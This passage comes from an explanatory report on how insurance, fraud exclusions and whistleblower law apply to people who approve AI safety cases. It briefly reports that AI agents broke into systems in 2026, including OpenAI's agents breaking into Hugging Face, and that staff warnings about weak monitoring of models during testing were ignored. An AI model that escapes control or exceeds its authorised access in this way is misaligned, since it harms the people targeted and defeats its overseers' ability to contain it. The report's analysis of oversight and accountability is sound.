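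Under this wording, a dishonest executive can keep cover by settling before final judgment, even after a judge has found fraud. The same wording protects an honest signer whom a claimant accuses of lying, because the insurer cannot refuse to pay based on the accusation alone. Some policies give less protection. If a policy excludes fraud that happened "in fact", the insurer can try to prove the fraud itself in a separate case against its own customer. If the exclusion applies after a final judgment in *any* case, a judgment in one lawsuit can end cover for another. A signer should look for the words "in the underlying action".

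### Who pays for the defence

Dole's policy counted defence costs as an insured loss, so the insurers had to pay for the defence while fraud was still undecided. But those costs came out of the same limit as damages. Defending the first suit used up the $15 million primary policy, the $10 million layer above it and part of the next. If a developer's executives and reviewers share one policy, the executives' defence costs could use up the limit before the reviewers go to trial.

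General liability insurers in the United States usually have a duty to defend policyholders, and defense costs usually don't reduce the amount available for damages. In *Gray v. Zurich* (1966), a driver accused a doctor of deliberately assaulting him after a traffic incident. The doctor's policy excluded intentional injury, but California's Supreme Court held that the insurer should have defended him because the evidence might have shown that he was only careless. Under that reasoning, an insurer could not refuse to defend a signer just because a negligence claim also alleged fraud.

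The insurer may be able to recover its defence spending later. D&O policies commonly require an insured person to repay defence costs if a court finally decides that the policy did not cover the claim. In *Buss v. Superior Court* (1997), California's Supreme Court let a general liability insurer seek reimbursement for defending claims that its policy could not possibly have covered, even without a repayment clause. But a signer may have little money left after a fraud judgment, so in practice insurers bear much of the risk of not being repaid.

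### California's bar on wilful acts

California limits cover for deliberate wrongs even if the policy has no fraud exclusion. Under California Insurance Code *§ 533* (1935), an insurer does not pay for a loss caused by "the wilful act of the insured", but it "is not exonerated by the negligence of the insured", so mistakes can still be covered. The California Supreme Court confirmed in *Century-National Ins. v. Garcia* that courts must read this rule into every insurance policy.

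"Wilful" has a narrow meaning. In *Shell Oil v. Winterthur* (1993), an appeal court applied section 533 where the insured meant to cause harm or knew that it was highly probable. Recklessness is not enough, and a deliberate breach of the law does not always qualify. In *City of Whittier v. Everest* (2023), police officers said their city had punished them for objecting to an unlawful practice. According to *California Insurance Code Section 533 Does Not Necessarily Bar Coverage*, the court held that section 533 did not automatically remove the city's cover.

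The table compares section 533 with an exclusion like Dole's, using the five degrees of fault from the invented example.

| Degree of fault | Exclusion like Dole's | Section 533 |
|---|---|---|
| Error without negligence | Cover continues | Cover continues |
| Negligence | Cover continues | Cover continues, by the section's own words |
| Gross negligence | Cover continues | Cover continues |
| Recklessness | Cover probably continues | Cover continues unless the signer knew harm was highly probable |
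| Fraud | Cover ends after a final judgment in that lawsuit | Insurer need not pay damages, even without a final judgment |

For fraud, the choice between Delaware and California law can therefore decide who pays. Dole had its headquarters in California, its executives lived and worked there, and a California broker arranged its policy. RSUI argued that California's section 533 applied. The Delaware Supreme Court chose Delaware law because Dole was a Delaware corporation and the insurance concerned its directors' and officers' duties under that state's law. It held that Delaware does not forbid insurance for fraud, because state law lets companies buy D&O insurance even for conduct they may not indemnify, and a ban would leave many victims unpaid.

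Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that it is also a Delaware corporation with a Californian office. A Delaware court would probably follow the Dole decision in a dispute over Anthropic's D&O cover, but a Californian court would not have to. The Delaware judges also accepted that Californian connections might prevail for a different kind of policy. Section 533 is more likely to apply to a San Francisco company's general liability policy than to its D&O cover.

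California has a stricter rule for lawsuits by public prosecutors. Section 533.5 of the California Code bars insurance policies from covering fines, penalties or restitution in criminal cases and in cases that the Attorney General or certain local prosecutors bring under the Unfair Competition Law. If that section applies to the Attorney General's November suit, OpenAI itself would have to pay any penalties and restitution. In *Adir International v. Starr* (2021), a federal appeals court held that the section also prevented a retailer's insurer from paying to defend such a suit. Section 533.5 does not mention penalties under SB 53, but many policies exclude fines anyway.

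English courts likewise refuse, on public policy grounds, to let people insure against their own deliberate fraud. They are more willing to allow insurance for recklessness. In *Burnett v International Insurance Company of Hanover* (2021), a Scottish appeal, a doorman at an Aberdeen bar killed a customer with a neck hold. His employer's policy excluded "deliberate acts", but the UK Supreme Court held that this phrase did not include recklessness, so the insurer had to pay.

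### When a colleague lied

Suppose an engineer hides the logs showing that the filters are off, and an honest signer approves the safety case. Whether the signer is still covered depends on whose dishonesty the exclusion concerns. Dole's exclusion required a judgment against "such Insured", so one person's fraud would not remove another's cover. An exclusion for fraud by "any insured" could remove everyone's cover. In *Century-National*, a couple's son set fire to their house, and their policy excluded deliberate acts by any insured. The court protected the parents only because California sets minimum terms for fire insurance, which liability policies do not have to meet.

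Section 533 does not by itself stop an innocent employer from recovering. In *Arenson v. National Automobile* (1955), California's Supreme Court made an insurer cover a father liable for a school fire his young son had set, because the father had done nothing wilful. A developer could make the same argument about an engineer who concealed test results. The argument would be harder to make about a chief executive, because the insurer would say that the executive's fraud was the company's own.

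England's leading recent case is *Discovery Land v AXIS* (2024). Stephen Jones, the senior partner of a two-partner law firm, defrauded clients who were buying Taymouth Castle. He took money they had sent him and secretly borrowed against the castle. The firm became insolvent, so the clients pursued its insurer. In England, the solicitors' regulator sets minimum terms for their insurance policies. Fenchurch Law's *Condonation and Aggregation* explains that these terms let an insurer refuse a claim for dishonesty only if all the partners committed or condoned it.

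AXIS argued that the other partner, Prentice, had condoned the frauds. The Court of Appeal disagreed, and AXIS lost, according to Murrin and Eacott (2024). But the court limited this protection. A partner who accepts a colleague's established practice of taking clients' money cannot rely on not having known of the particular theft, as the law firm Deneys notes. The condoned dishonesty must still have a causal link to the claim.

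On this reasoning, an approval committee member who trusted a dishonest colleague too readily would not have condoned the dishonesty. A member who knew that the colleague routinely altered test scores, and accepted it, might lose cover even for a false score they had never seen. But no regulator sets minimum insurance terms for AI developers, so an English developer's policy could easily have a wider exclusion than the one AXIS was required to offer.

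Companies often settle for all defendants at once, and it can be unclear how much the insurer owes if some of them are uninsured. The insurer, RSUI, wanted to divide Dole's settlement according to each party's share of the blame. The Delaware court instead made RSUI pay in full unless the uninsured parties' conduct had made the settlement larger. Under this rule, if a developer settled for both an insured executive and an uninsured consultant who had made the same mistake, the insurer could not halve its payment.

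### Errors the company already knew about

A claims-made policy usually excludes claims over mistakes that the insured knew about before the policy began and could have expected to lead to a claim. A signer can therefore lose cover without having lied to anyone. In *Selko v. Home Insurance* (1998), a case about a lawyer's policy, a federal appeals court asked what facts the lawyer actually knew, then whether a reasonable lawyer who knew them would have seen grounds for a claim. Under this test, the exclusion can apply even if the lawyer sincerely believed that nothing would come of the mistake.

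Suppose a developer renews its E&O policy every 1 January. In November 2026 an engineer tells the signer that nobody tested the contractors' route. The company fixes the filters and, seeing no sign of misuse, does not mention the gap to its insurer. In March 2027 a customer claims for losses that the gap caused. The 2026 policy does not cover the claim because it was not made that year, and the 2027 policy excludes it because the company knew of the problem before it renewed.

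The company could have avoided this by sending the 2026 insurer a "notice of circumstances" in November, describing the error and who might claim. Most claims-made policies then treat a later claim as if it had arrived in the year of the notice. The notice has to be specific. The signer often knows the details first, so the company's cover may depend on the signer telling the company promptly.

The policy's wording also determines whose knowledge counts. If the exclusion applies when "any insured" knew, an honest signer could lose cover because an engineer kept quiet about what they knew. Better policies apply the exclusion to each person separately.

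### Late notice

Many American claims-made policies also require the company to report a claim during the policy period or soon afterwards. Harvard University lost up to $15 million of cover by reporting a claim late. An advocacy group sued it in November 2014 over its use of race in admissions. Harvard told its main insurer promptly but did not tell its excess insurer, Zurich, until May 2017, more than a year after the deadline. Harvard argued that Zurich must have known about the case because it had been in the news. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that missing the policy's deadline ruled out cover, whether or not Zurich had known.

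California's courts require an insurer to show that late notice harmed it if the policy covers injuries whenever the claim arrives. They do not usually extend that rule to policies that make reporting within a fixed period a condition of cover. A developer with several layers of insurance, as Dole had, needs to notify every insurer.

### Mistakes in the application

An insurer that knew the filters were off might have charged more or refused to sell the policy. California's Insurance Code lets an insurer rescind a policy (cancel it from its start) if the company concealed an important fact, even unintentionally.

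A cyber insurance case from 2022 resembles the hypothetical filter gap. International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, had stated in its application to the insurer Travelers that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. After a ransomware attack, Travelers alleged that the company used it only for its firewall, not its servers. The company agreed to rescind the policy. The disputed statement was about where a safeguard ran. Safety cases make the same kind of claim, and an insurer may copy such claims into its application questions.

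English law treats an honest mistake less harshly than fraud. Under the Insurance Act 2015, an insurer that would have charged a higher premium had it known the facts can reduce the claim in proportion. If it charged £2 million but would have charged £3 million, it pays two-thirds of the claim, or £20 million on a £30 million claim. If it would have refused to sell the policy at all, it can cancel the policy but must return the premium. It can keep the premium only if the misstatement was deliberate or reckless.

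The Act also treats a company as knowing what its senior managers know and what a reasonable search would have revealed. A developer whose chief executive reads the internal criticism of a risk report could hardly claim not to know about the problems described there. Many D&O policies let the insurer cancel cover only for people who knew the application was wrong. Others treat everyone covered as knowing what the person who signed the application knew.

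### Admissions and settlements

Under the standard American general liability form, an insured person who takes on an obligation or makes a payment without the insurer's consent does so at their own expense. Directors and officers (D&O) policies usually require the insurer's consent before a settlement, and English policies often forbid any admission of liability. Insurers want these terms because an admission can make a claim impossible to defend.

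An insured who breaches a policy condition does not always lose coverage. Dole settled the second shareholder suit without its insurers' consent and still recovered from RSUI, although the trial judge thought the insurers' arguments about consent were reasonable. A signer should not rely on that result. A signer can tell the insurer what happened without admitting liability to a victim, and a factual statement that the filters were off is safer than a letter accepting blame for a death.

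### AI exclusions in 2026

These traps matter only if the policy covers AI at all. Until recently most policies did not mention AI, and insurers paid AI-related losses because the wording did not exclude them. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this "silent AI" coverage to ordinary policies about twenty years ago, which covered hacking losses that insurers had never priced. Insurers then excluded hacking and sold separate cyber policies. Lyons expects them to do the same with AI, but faster, because one faulty system can turn a single mistake into thousands of identical claims.

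In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional endorsements that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes injury, property damage and claims such as defamation "arising out of" generative AI, defined as a trained system that can create content or responses. CG 40 48 excludes only claims such as defamation. CG 35 08 excludes injury and property damage from policies covering finished products and completed work. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, said insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the endorsements (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

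CG 40 47 would be far worse for the signer in the invented example than any fraud exclusion, because it would probably leave even an honest signer with no general liability cover for the harm that the safety case was meant to prevent. The signer could argue that the deaths arose out of a person's careless reading, not out of generative AI, but that argument would probably fail because the contractor made the toxin with the model's help.

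Specialist policies are changing too. The insurer W. R. Berkley has a form, PC 51380, that removes D&O and E&O cover for any claim arising from the use, deployment or development of AI by anyone, according to the newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence. Almost everything an AI developer does is part of developing AI, so a D&O policy with this exclusion would be nearly worthless to it, and it has good reason to refuse one. Developers' customers may be less alert. Lucas (2026) warns in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that most have not checked their cover. A hospital with no insurance for a model's mistakes has more reason to sue the developer.

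Fewer policies exclude AI than the number of filings suggests. AIG asked for permission to use exclusions but told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" them immediately, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, still considers the retreat serious enough to propose four policy changes that would help build a market for AI insurance.

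Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and sets of exclusions. They found a similar mixture, in which insurers expressly cover some losses, exclude others, and leave the rest to older cyber, E&O and D&O policies that do not address AI. A signer cannot tell from a policy's name which group a wrong approval falls into.

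### Insurance for the largest developers

Some insurers sell AI cover. The reinsurer Munich Re has backed AI developers' performance guarantees for several years, and the start-up Armilla sells policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI tool makes costly errors. These products are better suited to a company whose chatbot gives customers the wrong prices than to one whose model might help cause mass deaths.

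The largest developers have bought some insurance of their own. According to the website AI Standard of Care, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had about $300 million of AI cover through the broker Aon, though some sources dispute the figure. That amount would cover six judgments of $50 million, the size of the hypothetical award in the previous section, but only 0.6% of the total if a disaster led to a thousand such judgments.

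Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also warned that the insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). Companies list every conceivable risk in IPO filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning does not prove that insurers have refused coverage. But Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover one loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The cost of its directors and officers (D&O) insurance is also rising, and it has promised some indemnities with no upper limit (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster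 could be too big*).

How a policy counts claims could matter as much as its limit. In *Discovery Land*, AXIS also argued that Jones's two frauds were one claim with one limit, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. For example, one careless approval might injure 1,000 people under a policy that pays up to $10 million per claim. If the policy treats all claims from one mistake as a single claim, the victims share $10 million. Otherwise, much more may be available, unless the policy has a yearly maximum.

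OpenAI has reportedly considered insuring itself by setting aside money, including investors' money, to pay claims. A company can also create its own insurer, called a captive. Delaware has let companies use captives for D&O cover since 2022, but the captive must exclude deliberate fraud once a final judgment in the underlying case has established it. This exclusion is much like the one Dole negotiated.

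Self-insurance can pay ordinary claims, but it protects a signer poorly if the company collapses. If the reserve is held in the company's own accounts, other creditors can claim it in bankruptcy. A captive insurer keeps its money separate, but a disaster large enough to ruin the developer could use that up too. An executive therefore has more reason to want a directors and officers (D&O) policy from an outside insurer, with a separate limit that only individuals can use. A reviewer below officer rank would have to ask to be added to it.

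Prickett (2026) reports in *‘Rogue’ AI raises liability and insurance questions for developers and deployers* that the 2026 break-ins by AI agents have led insurers to expect claims worth millions of dollars if people sue developers over such incidents. When insurers renew a developer's policies, they can now ask about particular escapes, and an incomplete answer could later give them grounds to cancel the coverage.

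That scrutiny could also improve sign-off. A blog post from LawAI, a research institute, argues that insurers can correct weak incentives to take care. A homeowner who fireproofs a house gets no reward for also protecting the neighbours, but an insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house. An insurer that covered several AI developers would have a similar reason to demand better safety cases, whereas a developer that insures itself gets no such outside check. The insurer would need enough money at stake to justify the effort and enough expertise to recognise a bad safety case. Anthropic's filing suggests that insurers may not yet have that expertise.

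## Whether a signer who finds an error will report it

A signer may learn months after a release that the safety case was wrong. In the invented example, an engineer might mention over lunch that the filters never ran for contractors. As far as anyone knows, nobody has been harmed. The signer can tell the company or keep quiet.

A fraud exclusion gives the signer a financial reason to report the gap. Until that lunch the approval was at worst negligent, and liability insurance generally covers negligence. If the signer hides the gap while customers continue to rely on the safety case, that may be fraud, which the insurance would not cover. The signer could also lose reimbursement from the employer, because the law in California and Delaware protects honest employees much better than dishonest ones.

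Under English law, silence alone is usually not deceit, but someone who makes a true statement must correct it if it becomes false before the listener acts on it. In *With v O'Flanagan* (1936), a doctor selling his practice accurately described its income in January. He then fell ill, and most of his patients had left by the time the sale went through in May. The Court of Appeal let the buyers cancel the sale because he had not told them. Under California's Civil Code, hiding a fact is deceit if the person had a duty to disclose it, or had disclosed other facts that mislead without it. A signer who has assured a customer that the filters run everywhere therefore takes a greater risk by staying silent than one who only approved an internal document.

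### A toy model of the decision

The following calculation is a simplification with invented figures. It compares the average cost of each choice to a signer who cares only about money:

- Silence costs p[qL + (1 − q)uL]
- Reporting costs c + p′uL

L is what the signer would personally lose if the error harmed someone and insurance paid nothing. The chance of harm is p if nobody corrects the error and p′ if somebody does. If the signer stays silent and harm follows, q is the chance that a court finds the signer concealed the error, which ends the insurance cover. Insurance covers only part of the loss even when the error was honest, and u is the share left to the signer. The loss to the signer's career from reporting the error is c.

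Suppose L is $5 million, p is 2%, p′ is 0.2%, q is 40% and u is 10%. If the signer stays silent and harm follows, there is a 40% chance of losing $5 million and a 60% chance of losing $500,000, for an average loss of $2.3 million. The chance of harm is 2%, so silence costs $46,000 on average. Reporting costs 0.2% of $500,000, or $1,000, plus the career cost. The signer is therefore better off reporting if the career cost is below $45,000.

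Without a fraud exclusion, silence would cost the signer only $10,000, because insurance would cover a concealed error like any other. Reporting would then be cheaper only if the career cost were below $9,000. The table shows how other changes affect this limit.

| Situation | Reporting pays if its career cost is below |
|---|---|
| Fraud exclusion, q = 40% | $45,000 |
| Fraud exclusion, but settlements cut q to 5% | $13,500 |
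| Fraud exclusion, q = 40%, but reporting forfeits cover | $36,000 |
| Fraud exclusion, q = 40%, but the company ignores the report | $36,000 |
| Insurance with no fraud exclusion | $9,000 |
| No insurance at all | $90,000 |

Many exclusions apply only after a final judgment, so a signer who settles before then keeps the cover. With q at 5%, most of the exclusion's effect disappears. A signer could also lose cover by reporting the error improperly, for example by accepting blame in a letter to customers without the insurer's consent. If both problems arise, the limit is only $4,500.

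A signer with no insurance has the strongest financial reason to report an error. Insurance removes most of that reason by paying for honest errors, and the fraud exclusion restores part of it. There are still good reasons to insure signers, since victims need someone who can pay them and careful people might refuse the job without cover.

### What the calculation leaves out

The exclusion gives signers a reason to report errors they know about, but it can also discourage them from looking for errors. Suppose reporting an error would cost a signer $20,000 in career damage. For a signer who knows about the error, reporting it is the cheapest choice, at a total cost of $21,000. A signer who never finds the error loses only $10,000 on average, because insurance still covers honest errors. On these figures, not knowing is cheaper whenever the career cost is above $9,000, which includes every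 signer whom the exclusion would persuade to report.

A signer cannot always avoid liability by refusing to learn about an error. In *The Star Sea* (2001), insurers argued that a ship's owners had deliberately ignored the defects that let a fire destroy it. The House of Lords accepted that deliberately refusing to confirm a suspicion can count as knowledge, but found that the owners had only been careless, so the insurers had to pay. That rule puts a signer at risk for stopping an engineer from confirming a suspected error, but not for never thinking to ask. A developer that wants to find its mistakes therefore needs someone other than the signer to check the safety case after release.

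Conscience can matter more than these sums. If the gap could lead to 1,000 deaths, cutting the chance of harm from 2% to 0.2% saves 18 lives on average, and many people would give up far more than $45,000 for that. But a conscientious signer may also be too optimistic, having already approved the model. If they believe harm is a tenth as likely as the figures above, with or without a correction, the limit falls from $45,000 to $4,500, and they may sincerely conclude that there is nothing worth reporting.

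Lawyers may advise the signer to say nothing, since a written account of the error would help a claimant and could breach an insurance condition. That is reasonable advice about what to tell victims, but the company cannot fix an error it doesn't know about. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that what employees tell the company's lawyers to help the company get legal advice is confidential. A signer can therefore usually report an error to those lawyers without giving claimants a document to use. However, the protection doesn't cover the underlying facts, and it belongs to the company, which can give the signer's account to a prosecutor.

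Fixing the error is also less damaging in court than signers may fear. Under California's Evidence Code, a claimant cannot use repairs made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent before it.

The employer largely determines how much reporting an error harms the signer's career. If dismissal would cost a signer $1 million in pay and shares, a 5% chance of dismissal is an expected loss of $50,000, which is enough to outweigh the exclusion. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, cites research by Kohn and colleagues as finding that employees who had reported internally accounted for more than 90% of the American corporate retaliation cases studied. This doesn't prove that internal reporting is riskier than going to a regulator, because most people who report a problem try their own employer first.

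### Limited immunity for pilots

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the TWA crew.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the collection of reports in 1976. NASA removes the names and sends each reporter a slip as proof of filing. If the FAA discovers the mistake in some other way, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if:

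- the pilot filed within 10 days of the mistake, or of becoming aware of it;
- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence; and
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

Like a fraud exclusion in an insurance policy, the pilots' scheme protects honest mistakes but not deliberate wrongdoing. Unlike the exclusion, it also rewards reporting. A pilot who makes an honest mistake and doesn't report it can have their licence suspended, whereas an insured signer who makes one keeps their cover until they conceal it.

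NASA has received roughly two million reports, so pilots and other aviation staff do use the scheme. That total does not show how many people would have reported without immunity, or how many mistakes still go unreported. A pilot whose error appeared on radar has more reason to file than one whose error nobody saw.

A similar scheme for AI would need to protect signers from different penalties. Signers have no licence for a regulator to suspend, and the FAA's waiver does not stop victims from suing. The most useful equivalent would be an employer's promise not to punish an honest error that the signer reports within a fixed time. Confidentiality would also be harder to provide, because a report about one developer's biological safety case would almost identify the person who filed it, whereas thousands of pilots fly similar approaches.

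### Disclosure at the University of Michigan

In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about its medical errors and offering compensation if its own review found the care unreasonable. Doctors and hospitals had long feared that such admissions would invite lawsuits. In 2010 Allen Kachalia and colleagues published a study of the programme in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, covering claims from 1995 to 2007.

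| Measure | Before | After full implementation |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Claims fell by 36% and lawsuits by 65%, and the hospital's liability costs also fell. But the study had no comparison hospital, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the study's later years, so the programme may not have caused all of the improvement. In 2018 Kachalia and other colleagues compared four Massachusetts hospitals that had adopted similar programmes with hospitals that had not. Some of the four had better trends in new claims and legal costs. Most other measures did not change significantly, and liability did not get worse at any of the four.

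These results are good evidence that an organisation can admit errors without a large increase in lawsuits, but weaker evidence about individual signers. Michigan's health system insured its own doctors through a captive insurer and often took legal responsibility in their place, so a doctor who admitted a mistake had much less to lose than the signer in the calculation. The 2010 study also counted claims, not how often doctors reported their errors. And a hospital usually discloses one injury to one patient, whereas a developer that discloses a gap in its filters might face claims from thousands of customers.

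### Whistleblower protection in California

SB 53 added section 1107.1 to California's Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces. The section prohibits a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" for reporting a breach of the law's rules on frontier AI or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report. They can report it to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

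SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds the boundary of this category unclear, but someone who approves safety cases should fall well inside it. Staff outside the category are still protected under an older California law when they report a breach of the law, including SB 53. Neither law clearly protects contractors. Legislators removed them from SB 53 late in the process, according to the California State Assembly committee analysis.

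In the invented example, the signer could report the filter gap to a manager as a catastrophic risk only if it could help someone kill more than 50 people with a biological weapon. If the gap was less dangerous than that, but the company was still telling the public that the filters ran everywhere, the signer could report the false statement instead.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the reporter every month, and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter, except those whom a report accuses. Anonymity may not help a signer much. If only the signer and one engineer know about a gap, the company can easily guess who reported it, and LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly stop a company from trying to find out. LawAI also notes that an employee may use the channel if they believe the report in good faith, but the ban on retaliation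 requires reasonable cause. Someone with an honest but poorly founded worry could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identified and dismissed them.

An employee who claims retaliation must show that the report probably contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision for legitimate, independent reasons without the report. The employee can also ask a court for a temporary order, and the court must consider whether the retaliation would frighten colleagues.

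These rules are less clear for someone who reports their own mistake. SB 53 protects the signer from punishment for reporting, but gives no immunity for the original error, so a victim could still sue. The company might argue that it dismissed the signer for the careless approval, not for the report. The signer could answer that the company learned of the carelessness only from the report and would not have dismissed them without it. That answer fits SB 53's wording but is untested, and judges may not want careless employees to gain job security by confessing.

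LawAI puts the state's maximum fine for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. Damages and the employee's legal fees in a private lawsuit are a more serious deterrent. Whether a report to the Attorney General leads to a correction depends on the office's expertise. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* argues that officials must be able to understand and test a claim that a model could help make bioweapons, and notes that the office has announced plans to hire an AI expert. The Attorney General must publish anonymised information about these reports every year from January 2027, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025).

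English law sets a lower threshold than SB 53 and does not require a risk of 50 deaths. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers, including many contractors, who report a danger to any individual's health or safety and reasonably believe that doing so is in the public interest. Like SB 53, the Act gives no immunity for the reporter's own mistake.

### Reporting inside Anthropic and OpenAI

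Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff can report possible breaches anonymously or by name. They can choose who receives the report from options that include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not work under that officer. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, the options must include a board member. This matters because the officer also approves risk reports and interprets the policy. If a staff report proves correct and involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly.

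Anthropic gives each unredacted risk report to at least 200 employees. Any of them could notice an error the signer missed, which partly makes up for signers who would rather not look for errors. In March 2026 Anthropic published a revised reporting policy that lets staff ask informally whether something might be a breach. A signer who is unsure whether a gap matters might find that easier than filing a formal report.

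As AIWI notes, the channel covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and an honest mistake in a risk report may not be one. If a safeguard stops working as a risk report described, Anthropic commits to tracking the change and disclosing it if it is noteworthy, generally in a later risk report, and the next one could be six months away. Anthropic took about that long to correct its February 2026 report, which had overlooked the contractors' platforms. A signer who discovers that filters are off should therefore report it directly to the people who can turn them on.

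The *Raising Concerns Policy* that OpenAI (2026) published in January covers contractors and interns as well as employees, so as written it protects more people than SB 53 does. It defines retaliation to include isolating someone or reducing their responsibilities. Staff can raise concerns through their managers, the compliance team or an anonymous "Integrity Line".

OpenAI's policy treats misconduct and safety concerns differently. For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, assigns an investigator and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team and relevant experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can send the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. Under the policy, this review is "not considered a formal investigation"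 and has no deadline.

The distinction gives an honest signer some protection, because breaking OpenAI's own AI safety rules counts as misconduct only if it was intentional. A careless mistake in applying the Preparedness Framework would normally be a safety concern, not a disciplinary matter. But "performance management" does not count as retaliation under the policy, and a manager could use that label for a poor review given after a signer admits a mistake.

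Neither company promises in its published policy to forgive an honest error that the signer reports promptly. Even if one did, the signer might not be able to enforce the promise. AIWI warns that internal policies do not create legal rights unless they do so explicitly, and that American technology companies' contracts usually let them dismiss staff at will.

### The warnings inside OpenAI

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. The New York Times saw the messages, and Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*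 (2026) reprints its story.

*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated channels for raising concerns. He also acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve its safety work faster. Nobody has shown that the monitoring the employees wanted would have prevented the break-in.

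The employees' experience illustrates the row in the table where the company ignores the report. It does not test whether people confess their own errors, because the employees were warning about a weakness in the company's testing and, as far as the story shows, had not approved that testing themselves. When the company ignores a report, the chance of harm stays at 2%, and a selfish signer gains nothing by reporting except proof that they did not conceal the problem. In the calculation, that proof is worth up to $36,000 with a fraud exclusion and nothing without one.

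An executive who ignores a warning may also be reckless rather than merely negligent. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, predicts that if someone sues OpenAI over harm by its agents, the Times headline will be "Exhibit One", and compares the case to the Ford Pinto. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages for a 13-year-old passenger burned when a Pinto caught fire. The trial judge had reduced the jury's award from $125 million. The evidence included Ford's own crash tests, which had shown that the fuel tank was dangerous.

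The emails would be better evidence than the headline because a warning sent to top executives can help to prove the fault required for punitive damages. California allows these damages against a company for an employee's conduct only if an officer, director or managing agent was personally at fault, for example by knowingly disregarding the danger. The state does not let companies insure against punitive damages, so a developer has a financial reason to discourage staff from putting warnings in writing, but an even better reason to act on the warnings.

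### Three dismissals in the autumn

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said the dismissals were for a "breach of trust" and violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

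Wang had co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme, and her account is the closest of the three to a signer reporting a mistake. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the company's oversight bodies, says that Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She had asked for that access to end, but the IT department had not removed it. She accidentally opened a sensitive message and, according to the letter, told the executive within minutes. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed that it fired her for this, and the mistake did not involve a safety case.

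Even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, it has not explained them well enough for other staff to know which conduct is safe. Korbak et al. argue that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak openly, and ask the company to set clear rules for working with outside safety organisations. They have an interest in portraying the dismissals this way, but the request is sensible. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to a private evaluator such as METR, so safety staff depend on the developer's rules to know what they may share.

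## What named sign-off has done in other industries

No court has yet judged anyone for approving an AI safety case, but engineers, military officers and accountants have signed comparable judgements for decades. When those judgements were disastrously wrong, some signers lost their licences and others kept their careers. The four accidents below led to only two criminal trials of individuals, and both ended in acquittal.

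### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981 two suspended walkways fell into the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. Jack Gillum, president of the structural engineering firm, had put his professional seal on the drawings, and his employee Daniel Duncan had run the project.

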